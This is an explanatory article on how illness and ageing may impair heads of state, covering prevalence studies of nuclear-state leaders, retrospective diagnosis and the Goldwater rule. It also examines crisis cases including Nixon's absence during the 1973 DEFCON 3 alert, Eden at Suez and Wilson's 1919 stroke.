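# Illness and cognitive decline in heads of state: effects on crisis decisions and on decisions about AI

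## Illness in office: basic terms, frequency and diagnosis from a distance

Many heads of state and government have been seriously ill in office, and many of them continued to govern. Physicians, historians and political scientists study how often illness has damaged a leader's judgment, and what a state can do when a leader can no longer do the job. The problem is most serious where one person can act quickly without anyone's consent, as a US president can in ordering the use of nuclear weapons. It also extends to newer subjects, including national leaders' decisions about artificial intelligence.

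A head of state, such as a monarch or president, formally represents a country, while a head of government, such as a prime minister, directs its executive. The US president is both. In some one-party states, the ruler may hold neither office. Mao Zedong, for example, governed China in his last years as chairman of the Communist Party. Writers on leaders' health therefore usually study whoever actually holds power.

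Impairment is a loss of mental or physical function large enough to affect how a leader does the job. The most important function for political decisions is probably executive function, the ability to plan, weigh options, hold back impulses and change course. It can fail while speech and memory stay normal, so a visitor may not notice the problem in conversation. Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities that interferes with everyday life. A stroke is the death of brain tissue after a clot or bleed cuts off its blood supply, and its effects depend on where the damage is. Strokes in the right half of the brain often cause anosognosia, an unawareness of one's own disability that results from the brain damage itself. A leader with anosognosia may sincerely insist that he is well, so his own account of his health is unreliable.

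A leader can be ill and still able to make decisions. Richard Seddon, prime minister of New Zealand from 1893 to 1906, had heart problems, yet Horrocks, Thomson and Wilson (2025) note in *Case studies of health-impaired prime ministers in Aotearoa New Zealand* that he ran several ministries alongside the premiership until a heart attack killed him on a voyage home from Australia. Joseph Ward, prime minister from 1928 to 1930, did much worse. He was ill in bed in December 1929 when police in New Zealand-administered Western Samoa shot 11 people dead, and the cabinet took three days to agree to send a ship. His illness explains only part of the delay, since the other ministers and the senior civil servants were away on holiday.

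A leader can also become incapacitated late in a single illness. According to the University of Otago, François Mitterrand kept his advanced prostate cancer secret as president of France, and his doctor concluded in late 1994 that he could no longer carry out his duties. He stayed in office until his term ended in 1995. Historians need separate evidence for when a leader fell ill and when the leader became incapacitated.

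Economic figures partly support the distinction. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, asked whether sick leaders lose power because they govern badly. If so, economic growth should fall as a chronically ill leader nears death. They found that it rose, and attributed this to leaders spending more to keep their supporters. But growth is a crude measure of how well a leader governs, because ministries can keep an economy running while the leader mishandles a decision that only he can make.

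*Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) argues that a psychiatric disorder does not in itself rule out effective leadership, and that many democracies have no standard for measuring "fitness to govern". Without one, people who call a leader impaired are relying on their own idea of what the job requires.

### How often it happens

Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd made the most direct attempt to count how often illness affects leaders in office, in a study published in *BMC Research Notes* in July 2025. They examined biographical data on the health of 51 deceased leaders of the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). From these data, they made their own judgments about whether a condition had probably affected a leader's work or hastened their departure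 from office.

Eight of the 51 leaders died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. *Dementia, Depression, and the Nuclear Button*, SciTechDaily's news report on the study, mistakenly counts these five as additional deaths. The eight had an average of 3.9 recorded health conditions each, ranging from one to ten, including depression, personality disorders, substance use and dementia from repeated small strokes. Another 15 left office alive, possibly because of their health, and averaged 2.9 conditions. Wilson's examples from this group include the Israeli prime ministers Ariel Sharon, whom a stroke left comatose, and Menachem Begin, who spent his last year in office isolated at home with severe depression.

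| Group | Leaders | Base | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died in office of chronic disease | 8 | 47 | 17% |
| Left office alive, health a possible reason | 15 | 39 | 38% |
| Both groups together | 23 | 51 | 45% |

Only the 45% is a share of all 51 leaders. The published 17% and 38% fit smaller groups, of 47 and 39 leaders respectively. The 39 are the leaders who left office alive, and the 47 are those 39 plus the eight. The other four presumably died in office by violence or accident, as John F. Kennedy did.

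The 45% combines leaders who died of illness in office with those who left alive for health reasons, so it doesn't measure the proportion of nuclear leaders who were unfit to govern. A leader who died of a heart attack may have been thinking clearly that morning. The paper only calls it plausible that illness had impaired all 15 of those who left alive. The university's announcement made a stronger claim, opening with the statement that health conditions had impaired "many former leaders". The count also omits impaired leaders who left office for other reasons. Wilson thinks that Addison's disease (a failure of the adrenal glands), back pain, steroids and amphetamines probably impaired Kennedy in 1961 and 1962, but Kennedy isn't counted because he was assassinated.

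Restricting a sample to dead leaders pushes the percentages up, because every leader who died in office qualifies, while a former leader who retired in good health and is still alive does not. This can leave out many leaders. Of the 3,167 in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's worldwide data, 749 were alive at the start of 2017.

Biographies also reveal how a leader's decisions turned out, which can bias a researcher's judgement of the leader's health. A researcher can rate an X-ray without knowing whose it is, but one who rates Kennedy knows about the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he authorised in 1961, and may look harder for an illness to explain it. Wilson links Kennedy's poor health to that failure and to his weak showing at the Vienna summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. But the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which many historians count as Kennedy's best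 performance, fell within the same two years of poor health. Wilson does discuss illness in that crisis, but as a probable cause of Khrushchev's decision to start it. Linking Kennedy's illness to his bad decisions while leaving out the good ones he made in the same period cannot show that illness made his decisions worse.

DW's *World leaders die younger, says British study* describes research that compared 279 national leaders from 17 countries with 261 runners-up who never held the office, to test whether governing shortens life. Nobody has a similar comparison group for studying leaders' judgment, because runners-up do not make a president's decisions.

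Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take a wider view, but they counted deaths, not impairment. In their data 7.4% of leaders died in office, ranging from 12.9% in regimes that depend on the smallest circle of essential supporters to 2.8% in those that depend on the broadest. They also coded the cause of death from the obituaries of 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, and attributed 446 of these deaths (43%) to chronic illness. Another 198 obituaries gave only "heart attack" or "natural causes", phrases the coders "learned to dread" because they don't show whether anyone could have foreseen the death. Leaders who lived ten years or more after office were classed separately, on the assumption that they had probably not been gravely ill in power. That assumption is reasonable for most cancers but not for slow brain diseases. Ronald Reagan died more than fifteen years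 after he left the White House, so the method would miss any signs of dementia near the end of his presidency. Wilson thinks such signs were likely, but this is still disputed.

None of these numbers measures the share of time in office that leaders spend impaired, which can be much smaller than the share of leaders who are ever impaired. If ten leaders each govern for five years and four of them are impaired for their last six months, 40% of the leaders are impaired at some point, but the impaired months make up only 24 of 600, or 4% of the total time in office. The share of time is the relevant figure for judging how likely a leader is to be impaired on the day of a crisis, and the study of 51 leaders did not set out to measure it.

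Small shares of time still add up across several countries. Assume that each of nine leaders is impaired 10% of the time, and that one leader's bad days have no connection with another's. The chance that all nine are well on a given day is then 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, 0.9^9, or about 39%. The chance that at least one is impaired is the rest:

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61, or about 61%.

On the same assumptions, there is a 23% chance that two or more leaders are impaired at once. The 10% is invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 4%, the chance of at least one impaired leader falls from 61% to 31%. The calculation also assumes that the nine leaders' bad days are independent. If they always coincided, the 61% would fall to 10%, and if they never overlapped, it would rise to 90%. The chance of a disastrous order is lower than the chance of impairment, because on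 most days no leader has to make a grave decision. Wilson proposes remedies ranging from medical assessments to requiring several people to authorise a launch.

### Diagnosis after the fact

Almost everything known about ill leaders of the past comes from retrospective diagnosis, which is made later from records and testimony, without examining the patient. Cancers and strokes leave marks that a surgeon or pathologist can find, so a surviving hospital record or autopsy report may settle the diagnosis. Depression, personality disorders and hubris syndrome (a proposed personality change after gaining great power) leave no such marks. For these, historians have only accounts of behaviour from people who had interests of their own.

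A doctor's notes from the time are sometimes the best source on a leader's illness, but they can mislead because the doctor has a patient to protect and often an employer to please. Dwight Eisenhower's physician described the president's 1955 heart attack as a digestive upset. In April 1974 a local doctor found that Norman Kirk, the prime minister of New Zealand, had a clot from his legs lodged in his lung. Kirk swore him to secrecy, and they agreed to call the illness flu in the official bulletin. A historian with only the bulletin would not have known that Kirk had a clot four months before his death.

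Under a dictator the medical record may be worth even less. *Tyrant's End*, a medical article on the death of Joseph Stalin, reports that a doctor named Pletnev diagnosed Stalin with megalomania and a persecution complex in 1937, just before being arrested, and was executed by firing squad in 1941. It also reports that the neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev privately called Stalin "paranoiac" in 1927 and had been poisoned by the next day. The second story depends on a remark to an assistant, and the poisoning is suspected but unproven. Doctors who saw what happened to their colleagues had good reason to write nothing down, so the remaining evidence is anecdotal.

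Memoirs fill some of the gap, usually after the leader is dead and the author is free to speak. Yevgeny Chazov, a Kremlin physician, wrote that his team found it harder and harder to make Leonid Brezhnev even appear to be an active and intelligent leader, according to The Moscow Times' *Before Putin, a String of Unhealthy Russian Leaders*. Chazov was in a position to know, but he was also explaining his own part in a deception and may have preferred to remember that he took part reluctantly.

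Witnesses gave contradictory accounts of the health of Michael Joseph Savage, the New Zealand prime minister who died of colon cancer on 27 March 1940. His party's newspaper described him on 7 March as "not only fit and looking very fit". John A. Lee, a member of parliament from the same party, remembered Savage at his last meeting with his colleagues resting his head on his hands and occasionally rousing himself to offer them a fight. Horrocks and colleagues point out that Lee wanted the leadership himself, but his account of Savage's physical condition still deserves more trust than the newspaper's, because Savage died within three weeks of its report. Lee also claimed that the cancer had affected Savage's mind, but almost no other witness supports this.

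Film does not depend on memory, since anyone can watch it again, but it records only behaviour, and one behaviour can have several causes. In 1984, television viewers saw Robert Muldoon, another New Zealand prime minister, slur his words as he answered questions at about one in the morning, after he had called a sudden election against the wishes of his party's leaders. He had been drinking all evening. He was also taking medicine for diabetes, and Horrocks and colleagues suggest that the drug and the alcohol together may have lowered his blood sugar enough to confuse him. It is impossible to tell from the footage whether he was simply drunk or had low blood sugar.

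Even a well-documented lapse can support more than one diagnosis. When Joseph Ward opened his election campaign in October 1928, he surprised his own candidates by promising to borrow £70 million in England. During the speech he asked his son whether the lights had failed. Horrocks and colleagues suggest a spell of confusion related to his diabetes. Ward may also have misread his notes because he could not see them properly, in which case the cause was poor eyesight rather than impaired judgment.

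### The Goldwater rule

When a politician is still alive, the weakness of diagnosis from a distance also raises an ethical question. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. It is named after Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. A magazine asked psychiatrists across the United States whether he was fit for the office, and many answered. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won.

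One argument for the rule against diagnosing public figures without examining them is that conduct that looks like mental illness may have another cause, such as a thyroid disorder or a drug's side effects. A psychiatrist may find that cause by interviewing the patient, taking a history and ordering tests, but can't do any of this from a television clip. Another argument is that psychiatrists have political preferences. If some of them diagnose politicians they dislike, the public has reason to discount what the profession says about anything else, and people with the same diagnosis see it used as an insult.

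Critics reply that an interview may reveal little about someone who has spent a career managing impressions, while decades of public conduct and the testimony of colleagues may reveal a lot. Researchers already use such material. *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025) estimated psychopathic traits in Cold War leaders from the ratings of expert informants, although informants who know how a leader's career turned out judge him with hindsight, as biographers do. The critics have a better argument. The doctors who have examined a leader owe him confidentiality, and some, like Eisenhower's, have misled the public, so if outside psychiatrists also keep silent, the discussion is left to people with less training.

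Much of this disagreement depends on whether the psychiatrist is asked to name a disorder or to judge how well a leader functions. Defenders of the rule have the stronger case on naming a disorder, because the evidence from a distance is thin and a mistake does harm. But a diagnosis is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish whether a leader can follow a briefing or remember yesterday's decision. People who were in the room can report on that without medical training. The rule does not bind them, or historians, journalists and doctors outside the association.

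## How illness changes a decision made under pressure

In a crisis, a leader has to understand the reports he receives, judge how far to believe them, and compare the options his advisers put to him. He has to ask for objections, or at least let people raise them, and then decide. If the next report contradicts the last, he may have to change his mind. He may have only an hour for all of this, late at night, when in a quiet week he could go through it twice. Under that pressure, a weakness that made no difference on ordinary days may show for the first time.

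Most of these steps depend on executive function, which *Cognitive decline and political leadership* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides into planning, decision-making, working memory, responding to feedback, inhibition and flexibility. A leader needs working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them, to compare the third option an adviser presents with the first. Inhibition keeps him from settling on the first option that appeals to him and lets him hear out someone who thinks he is wrong. Revising a decision takes flexibility and attention to feedback. People who lose executive function tend to persist with a response that has stopped working, act on impulse and miss their own errors.

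### Which conditions damage which steps

| Condition | Step most at risk | How it does the damage | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal aging | Taking in reports | Slower thinking, weaker recall of new material | Permanent, gradual |
| Disease of the brain's small vessels | Comparing options, revising | Damages the connections between brain regions | Permanent, often worsening in steps |
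| Alzheimer's disease | Taking in reports | New information does not stay in memory | Permanent, worsening |
| Stroke in one place | Depends on the place | Can disable one function at once | Sudden, sometimes with recovery |
| Pain or fever | Taking in reports | Pain takes up attention, and high fever can cause confusion | Hours to days |
| Sedatives | Taking in reports, revising | Slow thinking and blur memory of what was said | Hours |
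| Stimulants | Judging reports, hearing dissent | Raise confidence along with alertness, and can cause suspicion | Hours |
| High-dose steroids | Deciding | Can cause elation, sleeplessness and haste | Days to weeks |
| Alcohol | Deciding | Weakens restraint and narrows attention | Hours |

The rows on aging, Alzheimer's disease and stroke follow Gong and colleagues. The other rows are based on general clinical knowledge about patients. Matching any condition to a step is an inference, because doctors can't run trials on presidents in a real crisis.

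The lasting conditions differ in how much warning they give. According to Gong and colleagues, a small stroke in a critical spot can cause major disruption immediately, whereas the brain may compensate for widespread damage for a long time before it reaches a tipping point. A leader with widespread damage could therefore perform normally for years. Lost sleep and a flood of new information could plausibly end this compensation, so the first symptoms might appear during a crisis. A stroke in the right half of the brain can cause anosognosia, an unawareness of one's own impairment, which leads a leader to misjudge reports about himself. Historians suspect this happened to Woodrow Wilson after his stroke in 1919.

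Historians find the temporary conditions harder to trace, because their effects depend on the dose and the hour. A leader who takes a stimulant in the afternoon and a sedative to sleep may be alert during the day and muddled at midnight. The effects of steroids are especially easy to misjudge. A patient with Addison's disease takes them to replace hormones that his adrenal glands no longer make. The right dose restores him to normal, too little leaves him weak and sometimes confused, and too much can make him elated. Historians who know that a president took steroids can therefore conclude little about his judgement unless they also know the dose.

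### Aging and executive function

In *Executive dysfunction, brain aging, and political leadership*, Fisher, Franklin and Post (2015) report that executive function declines significantly from age 60, while language and memory generally hold up. They connect the decline with shrinkage of the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, which is critical for executive function), disease of the white matter that links brain regions, and microbleeds (tiny leaks from small blood vessels). They conclude that "we should probably assume" that a significant proportion of political leaders over 65 have impaired executive function.

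Fisher and colleagues' historical example is Ariel Sharon, who had cerebral amyloid angiopathy, a disease in which protein builds up in the walls of the brain's arteries and makes them liable to bleed. They argue from the state of his blood vessels that this kind of damage can produce executive dysfunction. To show that his decisions suffered, they would need evidence about the decisions.

The inference from an average decline to "a significant proportion of political leaders" is also weaker than it looks, because average scores can fall while most people stay well above what their job requires. Gong and colleagues cite research in which 12–18% of people aged 60 or over had some features of mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline that is milder than dementia. Working professionals are a closer comparison for politicians. When Yale New Haven Hospital screened 141 medical staff under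 a policy for late-career practitioners, 24% had minor abnormalities and kept their credentials. Another 18, all over 70, had cognitive deficits. Six of them retired, and twelve agreed to work under close supervision with a narrower practice. Nearly two-thirds of those screened had neither result, but about 13% had deficits while the hospital was still trusting them with patients.

Experience makes up for some of the loss. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which older surgeons' patients had higher death rates in operations to clear the carotid artery and more recurrences after keyhole hernia repair. But obstetricians with more decades of practice had fewer maternal complications. Experience may protect familiar work better than work that demands speed or a new technique, though three studies of different procedures can't establish this. Vocabulary and expert knowledge stay fairly stable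 until about age 80. An older leader may recognise a familiar adversary's bluff sooner than a younger one would, but forget a detail that an aide gave him twenty minutes earlier.

Some abilities that matter in a crisis may improve with age. Fortune describes two 2010 studies by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who found that people aged 65 to 80 were much better at bringing several perspectives to a problem, allowing for compromise and recognising the limits of what they knew. A leader needs these abilities to listen to dissent, but using them takes time, and a slower thinker has less of it when a deadline is near. A leader also cannot count on being one of the exceptional people journalists call "super-agers". In an opinion piece in The Intrinsic Perspective, a neuroscientist objects that the few long-term studies of super-agers differ widely and that none has lasted long enough to show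 that anyone is immune to decline. The objection about the studies' length is sound. Age is a good reason to examine a leader, but nobody should draw conclusions about him from his age alone.

Ordinary conversation is a poor test for cognitive decline because it relies on vocabulary, old memories and expert knowledge, the abilities that decline last with age. A visitor also makes the conversation easier by choosing the subject, asking one question at a time and supplying names the leader can't recall. Most of the questions are ones a politician has answered many times before.

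The tests that psychologists use for executive function remove this help. In the harder part of the Trail Making Test, a person is timed while drawing a line from 1 to A to 2 to B and so on, which requires keeping two sequences in mind and switching between them. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the person sorts cards by a rule that they must work out from being told "right" or "wrong", and the examiner then changes the rule without warning. Someone who has lost flexibility keeps sorting by the old rule, however often they are told they are wrong. A head of state with this problem might still be charming in conversation, but would be dangerous in a crisis where the reports changed every half hour.

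### The night of 24–25 October 1973

A leader with no known brain disease can also drop out of a crisis decision. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. By 24 October a cease-fire was failing, and Israeli troops had trapped Egypt's Third Army, some 20,000 soldiers, beside the Suez Canal. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, had negotiated the cease-fire in Moscow, then privately told the Israelis that they could overrun the deadline a little. They overran it by far more than he intended. Meanwhile, Democrats in Congress were calling for Nixon's impeachment. On 20 October he had forced the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal.

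Nixon was reportedly drinking heavily in the days after the dismissal. According to the US defence secretary's Historical Office, he telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the 24th and said that his enemies wanted to kill him and that he might physically die. Kissinger remembered him "as agitated and emotional as I had ever heard him". Kissinger had just spoken to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, about a proposal to send Soviet and American troops to the Middle East, but he did not mention it to Nixon. The office's historians describe the president as distraught and "perhaps incapacitated", but do not say whether he had been drinking that night.

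At 9:35 p.m. Dobrynin called again and read out a letter to Nixon from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev wanted the two countries to enforce the cease-fire together. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. When they talked again at 10:20, Kissinger said that Nixon "would just start charging around". Haig nevertheless insisted that the president had to be part of everything Kissinger did, and that the meeting should be at the White House, not the State Department. At the White House, Kissinger could act as national security adviser, and so more plausibly in Nixon's name.

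Seven unelected officials met at about 10:40. They included Kissinger, Haig, CIA director William Colby, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and defence secretary James Schlesinger, who reportedly told commanders in 1974 to check unusual presidential orders with him. There was no vice president to attend, because Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks earlier and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford. Moorer pointed out that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, which might mean that Moscow needed the planes for troops.

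At 11:41 p.m. Moorer, on Schlesinger's direction, ordered US forces around the world to DEFCON 3. DEFCON is a scale of military readiness from 5, normal peacetime, to 1, the highest. US forces had not been this prepared for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The group also ordered two aircraft carriers to join a third in the eastern Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division. Two messages went out in Nixon's name. According to the notes in *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, a volume of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, one was sent to President Anwar Sadat of Egypt at 11:55 p.m., and the other, the reply to Brezhnev, was delivered at 5:40 a.m. Later that morning Haig told Nixon what had happened, and Nixon approved it.

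Nixon said at a press conference on 26 October that he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight", but the order was given earlier. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he wrote that he told Haig to hold a meeting with Kissinger and suggested "the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Library (2023) also credits him with the order. Schlesinger remembered Haig leaving the room from time to time and returning to report what the president had or had not agreed to.

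The official historians suggest either that Haig staged these exits to make the others believe that Nixon was in command, or that Schlesinger misremembered. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, writes that Kissinger put US forces on alert at the White House meeting. Quandt (2023), who worked on the National Security Council staff during the war, calls Kissinger the key American decision-maker once Watergate had distracted Nixon. Haig may have spoken with Nixon without Kissinger ever learning of it. Still, what Kissinger and Haig said on the telephone that night is better evidence than Nixon's later account, because his presidency was at stake.

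Nixon's absence did the most harm to how his advisers judged reports. Kissinger told Haig that he didn't think the Soviets "would have taken on a functioning president", and the others shared this fear. They assumed that Soviet leaders understood Watergate as well as they did, but the Kremlin had only a vague idea of it. Kissinger also suspected that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to make the threat. The official history found that Brezhnev had added it himself, as a bluff, because he believed, largely correctly, that Kissinger had let the Israelis break the cease-fire. Kissinger raised the possibility that the Soviets felt deceived, but Schlesinger did not know that Kissinger had allowed the Israelis extra time. With Nixon absent, nobody in the room outranked Kissinger, who was in effect chairing a discussion of a complaint against himself.

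There was little dissent. A member of Kissinger's staff later joked that the principals that night had been "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger". In Moorer's notes, Schlesinger says little. But when Kissinger suggested telling the Israelis to attack the Third Army if Soviet troops arrived, Moorer warned that this would give Moscow an excuse to intervene. Nobody warned Dobrynin of the alert. He complained to Haig, in a conversation the National Security Archive has published, that Kissinger and his deputy had kept him waiting five hours for a reply when they could have called him. Washington had consulted only Britain among the NATO allies.

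Whether the president's absence made the decision worse depends on the state Nixon would have been in had he attended. On 14 October, when Kissinger hoped to end the military airlift of supplies to Israel after a day, Nixon insisted on continuing it, arguing that the United States would get as much blame for three planes as for 300. The official historians think he understood the problem far better than Kissinger did. Earlier in the war he had also told Kissinger to join Brezhnev in imposing a peace settlement, but Kissinger refused, according to the National Security Archive. If Nixon had been thinking as he was on those occasions, he might have treated Brezhnev's letter as an offer as well as a threat.

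Nixon might have done more harm on 24 October by attending the meeting. Two days later he boasted to reporters about his firm answer to Brezhnev. Kissinger was furious, and Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, noted that Haig telephoned him right after the press conference, worried about the impression Nixon had made. Leaving Nixon asleep was probably better than waking him in that condition, but worse than having a president who was able to work.

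The group was also lucky that Brezhnev, though angered by the alert, rejected advice to mobilise Soviet forces. He said of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." He suspected that troubles at home had strained Nixon's nerves, and he attributed the alert to the president's state of mind, although Nixon had almost certainly not ordered it. On 25 October the Security Council called for a lasting cease-fire and the crisis eased. In *Brezhnev and Nixon*, the historian Radchenko (2018) attributes the danger to bad crisis management, and the mistakes on both sides support him.

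### Three checks before blaming an illness

People who know that a leader was ill are quick to blame the illness for whatever went wrong. Three checks guard against this.

1. Timing. Did the leader's conduct change when his health did?
2. Precedent. Had he acted this way before he fell ill?
3. Substitution. Would a healthy leader in the same position, with the same reports and advisers, have done the same?

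Timing, precedent and comparison with a healthy leader can all help show whether illness changed a decision, but none is conclusive. A slow disease has no clear starting date, so timing may be impossible to establish. Illness can exaggerate an old habit, so a precedent doesn't rule it out. Comparison with a healthy leader requires a guess about someone who was never there, although colleagues who saw the same reports make a fair stand-in if they weren't simply deferring to the leader. This comparison matters most, because healthy leaders make bad decisions too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an article on how leaders misjudge nuclear risks, points out that time pressure pushes people to trust feelings over facts. It also describes war games in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

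The timing is consistent with Nixon's condition having affected his role in the crisis. He was giving Kissinger clear orders on 14 October 1973, but ten days later his chief of staff would not wake him. However, Kissinger was already working around him when the war began, which makes it harder to tell how much Nixon's condition mattered. On the morning of 6 October, Kissinger waited two and a half hours before telling Nixon that war was close. The National Security Archive notes that he had already made a series of calls, starting with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin.

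A healthy president would probably also have raised the alert level, perhaps after calling Dobrynin, which further weakens the case that Nixon's condition changed the decision. Any president would have seen the signs that Moorer described. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA papers gave another reason for the alert, intelligence that the Soviet Union was delivering nuclear weapons to Egypt. Nixon's condition does more to explain who made the decision than what they decided.

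In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, secretly agreed with France and Israel to attack Egypt. The invasion went ahead, and Britain soon had to withdraw. A gall bladder operation on Eden had gone badly wrong in 1953. The Independent reported that David Owen, a former foreign secretary and a doctor, had found a paper by Eden's physician confirming that Eden had been prescribed drinamyl, a mixture of amphetamine and barbiturate. The drug can impair judgement and cause paranoia, and people around Eden described erratic, restless behaviour. But Eden had told President Eisenhower on 27 July that Britain must be ready to use force in the last resort, and he kept to that position for three months, so a single bad day or dose can't explain the policy.

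The other evidence on whether illness changed Eden is mixed. Cook (2021) notes that an early biographer had hinted at his temper, vanity and indecision. On the night before he resigned in 1955, Winston Churchill told his secretary that he didn't believe Eden could do the job of prime minister, according to Prospect's *The shadows of Suez*. But as foreign secretary in 1954, a year after the operation, Eden had agreed to withdraw British troops from the canal zone, so his use of force against Egypt was new.

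The strongest argument against blaming Eden's illness for the Suez war is that another leader might have made the same decision. *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis*, a thesis, concludes that many senior ministers joined in the secret agreement and that the party in parliament would have supported the policy however ministers had arrived at it. A writer in The Spectator (1958) had already called it unfair to blame only Eden's illness when his colleagues shared the responsibility, though some of them may have been deferring to him. There is also disagreement about whether the policy was wrong. One of the two biographers discussed in the London Review of Books' *Anthony Eden* thinks it was absolutely justified. When Eden later went abroad to recover, his ministers managed the withdrawal without him, which the New Statesman (2020) treats as proof that a cabinet can function through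 a long absence. Illness and drugs may well have made Eden more irritable and less willing to listen, but there is little evidence that they caused the war.

John F. Kennedy's meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 is the weakest of the three cases for blaming illness. Kennedy, who was ill and taking steroids and amphetamines, let Khrushchev draw him into an argument about ideology, did badly and knew it. The timing is inconclusive, because he was still ill during the Cuban Missile Crisis the following year, when he did much better. If his doctors had brought his back pain and the drugs under better control by then, as some biographers hold, the timing would support the medical explanation. Precedent doesn't help, because Kennedy had been ill for most of his adult life and there is no healthy period to use for comparison. As for substitution, any new president would have arrived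 in Vienna weakened by the Bay of Pigs a few weeks earlier, and Khrushchev would have pressed him just as hard over Berlin. Kennedy's own explanation afterwards was that Khrushchev thought he was young and inexperienced.

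## Clear speech, disputed judgment: Woodrow Wilson after his 1919 stroke

Illness explains Woodrow Wilson's greatest defeat better than it explains Eden's or Kennedy's, though historians still dispute how much. Wilson, president of the United States from 1913 to 1921, had a stroke on 2 October 1919 that paralysed his left side. The Senate was then debating the Treaty of Versailles, which he had negotiated himself. The treaty ended the First World War with Germany and set up the League of Nations, an international body meant to prevent further wars. Wilson refused the changes that many senators wanted, and the Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. All this time he could talk, joke and follow a briefing, so people who met him could honestly call his mind clear, but nobody tested whether he could still weigh a compromise.

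### What Dr. Dercum found

The best medical evidence is *Dr. Dercum's Memoranda* (1919), the notes of Francis Dercum, a Philadelphia neurologist who examined Wilson four times that October. Wilson's own physician, Rear Admiral Cary Grayson, met Dercum at the station on the afternoon of the stroke and described the warning signs. On 25 September, during a speaking tour in support of the treaty, Grayson had noticed saliva on the president's pillow and a slight droop on the left side of his face. The droop soon went away, but Grayson insisted on returning to Washington, though Wilson objected vigorously. On 1 October Wilson took a short walk and watched a film. The next morning his left leg felt numb and weak, and he sank to the floor when he tried to walk. The weakness spread slowly to his left arm and face, but he did not lose consciousness.

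By half past four Wilson's left arm and leg were completely limp, and he had lost much of the feeling on that side. He was drowsy and a little slow to answer, but he spoke distinctly, and Dercum called his answers "entirely responsive". Dercum diagnosed a severe paralysis, probably due to a clot in the right middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the outer surface of that side of the brain. He thought a bleed unlikely because the weakness had come on gradually and then stopped spreading. By 18 October some feeling had returned, but Wilson still could not move the arm or leg at will. He was answering questions "readily, cheerfully and accurately", and when Dercum mentioned his abdominal muscles, he smiled and called them "abominable".

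Some later accounts are more dramatic. In *Ailing, Aging, Addicted* (1993), the neurosurgeon Park wrote that the paralysis came on suddenly, and *Washington Monthly* reported that Wilson fell unconscious. Though second-hand, Dercum's account of that morning is the better source because he heard it from Grayson within hours.

The sources also disagree about Wilson's eyesight. A stroke like his can remove the left half of what both eyes see, so the patient misses the beginnings of lines and people standing to the left of the bed. *Woodrow Wilson's hidden stroke of 1919*, a neurosurgical paper by Menger, Storey and colleagues (2015), cites a biography to report that the eye specialist George de Schweinitz found such a loss on 4 October. Dercum, who examined Wilson with de Schweinitz that morning, wrote that his colleague could find none. Dercum had suspected some loss two days earlier, when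 Wilson was too tired for a proper test, so a brief loss is possible. The evidence does not support a lasting loss that would have stopped Wilson reading his papers.

### How a stroke can spare speech and impair insight

In most right-handed people, the left half of the brain is mainly responsible for producing and understanding words. The right half does more to direct attention to the left side of the body and the space around it, and to interpret other people's tone and expressions. The right middle cerebral artery also supplies part of the frontal lobe, which supports executive function. A patient with a clot in that artery can therefore talk normally and still be inattentive, rigid or unaware of what is wrong with him.

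Anosognosia is the extreme form of this unawareness. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named it in 1914, five years before Wilson's stroke. *Blind to Their Blindness* (Phelps, 2014), a history of the diagnosis, describes Babinski's first two patients. Both were paralysed on the left side, apparently by a stroke, but recognised their families and conversed normally. When Babinski asked them to raise the paralysed arm, they ignored him. After repeated requests, one answered, "There, it's done," while her arm lay still beside her. One explanation is that the brain normally checks an intended movement against signals from the limb, and that if a stroke damages this check, intending to move can feel the same as moving.

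Wilson, unlike Babinski's patients, appeared to know he was paralysed when Dercum saw him on 11 October. The chief nurse told Dercum that the president had moved his left arm and leg at various times. Wilson interrupted to say that the leg's movement was "purely mechanical", which Dercum took to mean that he had not willed it. Dercum asked him to move the limbs, and he couldn't. Someone unaware of his paralysis would have had no reason to correct the nurse. Wilson may have been unaware of it in the first days after the stroke, since anosognosia often fades, but Dercum recorded no sign of this.

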